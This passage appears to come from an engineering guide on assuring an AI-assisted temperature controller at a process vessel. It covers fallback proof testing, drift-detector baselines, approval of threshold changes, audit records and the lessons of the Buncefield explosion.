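A fallback that worked at commissioning may have failed since. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that hidden failures become more likely over time until a test or a real emergency reveals them. Suppose the switch to PID develops a hidden fault once in 25 years on average. If engineers test it every month, it is out of order about 0.2% of the time. This rises to about 2% with a yearly test and almost 10% with a test every five years, which is nearly the whole allowance of one miss in ten.

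A test also has to cover the whole chain. HSE observes that periodic tests sometimes miss failures, for example because staff cannot test a component during operation, a test would endanger people or destroy the part, or the method is inadequate. In HSE's example of partial testing, the untested component accounts for most of the risk by the time of the full test at four years.

At the vessel, an operator can switch to PID for an hour each month without disturbing the process. This tests the PID program but not the sensor wiring or the valve's emergency closure. So before each planned stop, when some cooling does no harm, the engineers should feed a signal equivalent to 91 °C into the sensor's wiring and time how long the valve takes to close. The vessel's false trips can't replace this test because they rarely involve the 90.5 °C limit.

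Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* makes comparison with earlier results part of the test procedure. If a valve takes 4.0, 4.4 and 4.9 seconds to close in successive tests, the trend shows wear that recording only "pass" would miss.

### When "normal" moves

The engineers need a new baseline for the drift detectors after they retrain the model, clean the heating surface or replace a sensor, because the old data no longer describes normal running and would cause constant alarms. If the software updates the baseline automatically, it may start treating a fault as normal.

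Suppose an attack or sensor ageing lowers the control sensor's reading by 1 °C a month, and the software resets the "normal" difference between the two sensors at the end of each month. The difference never grows by more than 1 °C between resets, so the 1.5 °C alarm never sounds. After ten months the liquid is at 90 °C, and about two weeks later the safety sensor's reading trips the fixed 90.5 °C limit. If the software had kept the original "normal" difference, the alarm would have sounded after six or seven weeks, with the liquid at 81.5 °C.

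Drift detectors have the same problem if they compare new data only with recent data. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of online shopping data, calls this kind of baseline a moving reference. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* notes that short comparison windows suit sudden changes but may miss gradual ones.

This mistake is easier to make because of a common rule of thumb that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. The rule appears in joint guidance on AI data from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2025), which also recommends regular retraining on current data. An operator who follows both pieces of advice could retrain the model on data that an attacker has slowly falsified. The guidance also recommends cleaning the data before every retraining, but that helps only if the false readings look unusual.

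A small amount of bad training data can make an anomaly detector much worse. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on normal data from a water treatment testbed and then added attack data, as if someone had mistaken it for normal. The added data equaled 1% of the original set, or about seven hours for a month of plant records. The F1 score below combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were real, and a perfect score is 1.

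| Detector | F1 with clean training data | F1 with 1% attack data added |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder, a neural network for sequences | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.34 |

Two simpler detectors, based on principal component analysis and a support vector machine, started lower, at about 0.81, but lost no more than 0.07 in any test. The researchers set every alarm threshold with clean, correctly labelled data. Software that updates its own baseline has no such data, so it could do worse. The results come from one testbed, and most detectors had near-default settings.

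A new baseline should therefore start with a known event, such as a cleaning in the maintenance log, and a person should approve it. At the vessel, the engineers first check both sensors against a separate thermometer. They keep the old baseline, and they compare the new one with the original from commissioning so that small updates cannot add up unnoticed. They then repeat the fault tests that depend on the baseline.

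### Approving threshold changes

A threshold change can weaken protection as much as a new model can. Suppose the night shift is tired of nuisance alarms and raises the permitted difference between the sensors from 1.5 to 3 °C. The alarms stop, but a faulty sensor can now mask twice as much overheating. If nobody records the change, the next shift will assume the old limit still applies.

Each request to change a threshold should include the old and new values, the reason, and the effect on the margin below the trip. Someone other than the requester should approve it, and engineers should repeat the affected tests before the change takes effect. A temporary change should expire automatically, for example at the end of the shift. If a sensor that is wearing out causes nuisance alarms, the plant should replace the sensor and keep the threshold as it is.

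Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping a learned component's specifications under version control and updating them when the model, its training data or its operating conditions change. This practice also matters when a plant goes back to an older model. Staff at the ENEOS plant told Yokogawa that they could return to their current model at once if its successor failed. At the vessel, going back would also mean restoring the old model's baselines and thresholds, since the new ones might not suit it.

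### What an auditor should ask for

British inspectors already request much of this evidence for conventional safety systems. HSE's *Discipline guidance* calls for the test frequency and how the plant derived it, the test procedures with example documents, and a procedure for dealing with faults. For AI, Japan has the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. They include a format for recording the actions taken and seven completed examples of reliability records, according to *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, a summary from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA).

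| Record | What to check at the vessel |
|---|---|
| Calculation of each limit | The 90.5 °C limit follows from measured delays, overshoot and sensor error |
| Fault tests | The results belong to the model version now in use and include the failures |
| Fallback tests | The tests took place on time and covered the sensor wiring and the valve |
| Changes to thresholds and baselines | Each has a reason, an approver and, if temporary, an end date |
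| Decision log | It contains the model's inputs, outputs and version, and shows which controller was active |
| Fallbacks and resets | Each has a cause, and an authorised person returned control to the model |

ISACA notes that the decision log lets auditors review an AI-influenced outcome afterwards. CISA and its partners want the log to identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. Otherwise, an auditor could not tell whether the model or an operator had opened a valve.

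A safeguard can stop working even when its paperwork is complete. The fuel depot at Buncefield in England, which exploded in December 2005, had no AI, but it had two safeguards against overfilling a petrol tank. The official report, Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, states that the level gauge stuck and the independent high-level switch was inoperable. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) reports that the gauge reading stopped changing at about 3 a.m. while petrol kept flowing in at 550 cubic metres per hour. By 5:20, when the tank should have been full, almost 1,300 cubic metres had flowed in without any change in the reading. A simple comparison of flow and level would have revealed the fault within minutes.

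The gauge had been sticking intermittently for months, since August, according to Human Factors 101, a website on human error in industry. The switch needed a padlock to hold it in its working position, but nobody had fitted one because the supplier had not explained why it mattered. According to an analysis by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, staff used alarm clocks to time the filling of tanks, and the alarms that relied on the gauge were effectively disabled.

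One lesson in SHP's *Need to maintain operations outweighed safety, Buncefield report reveals* is that audits must test whether people use the safety systems. At the vessel, the equivalent of Buncefield's alarm clocks might be an operator who checks the liquid with a hand-held thermometer because the screen is unreliable. Other bad signs are alarms that were switched off temporarily but are still off months later, thresholds that only get looser, identical results in every test, and a fallback that nobody has used since commissioning. An auditor can check the fallback by asking the operator on shift to switch the vessel to PID and timing the switch.
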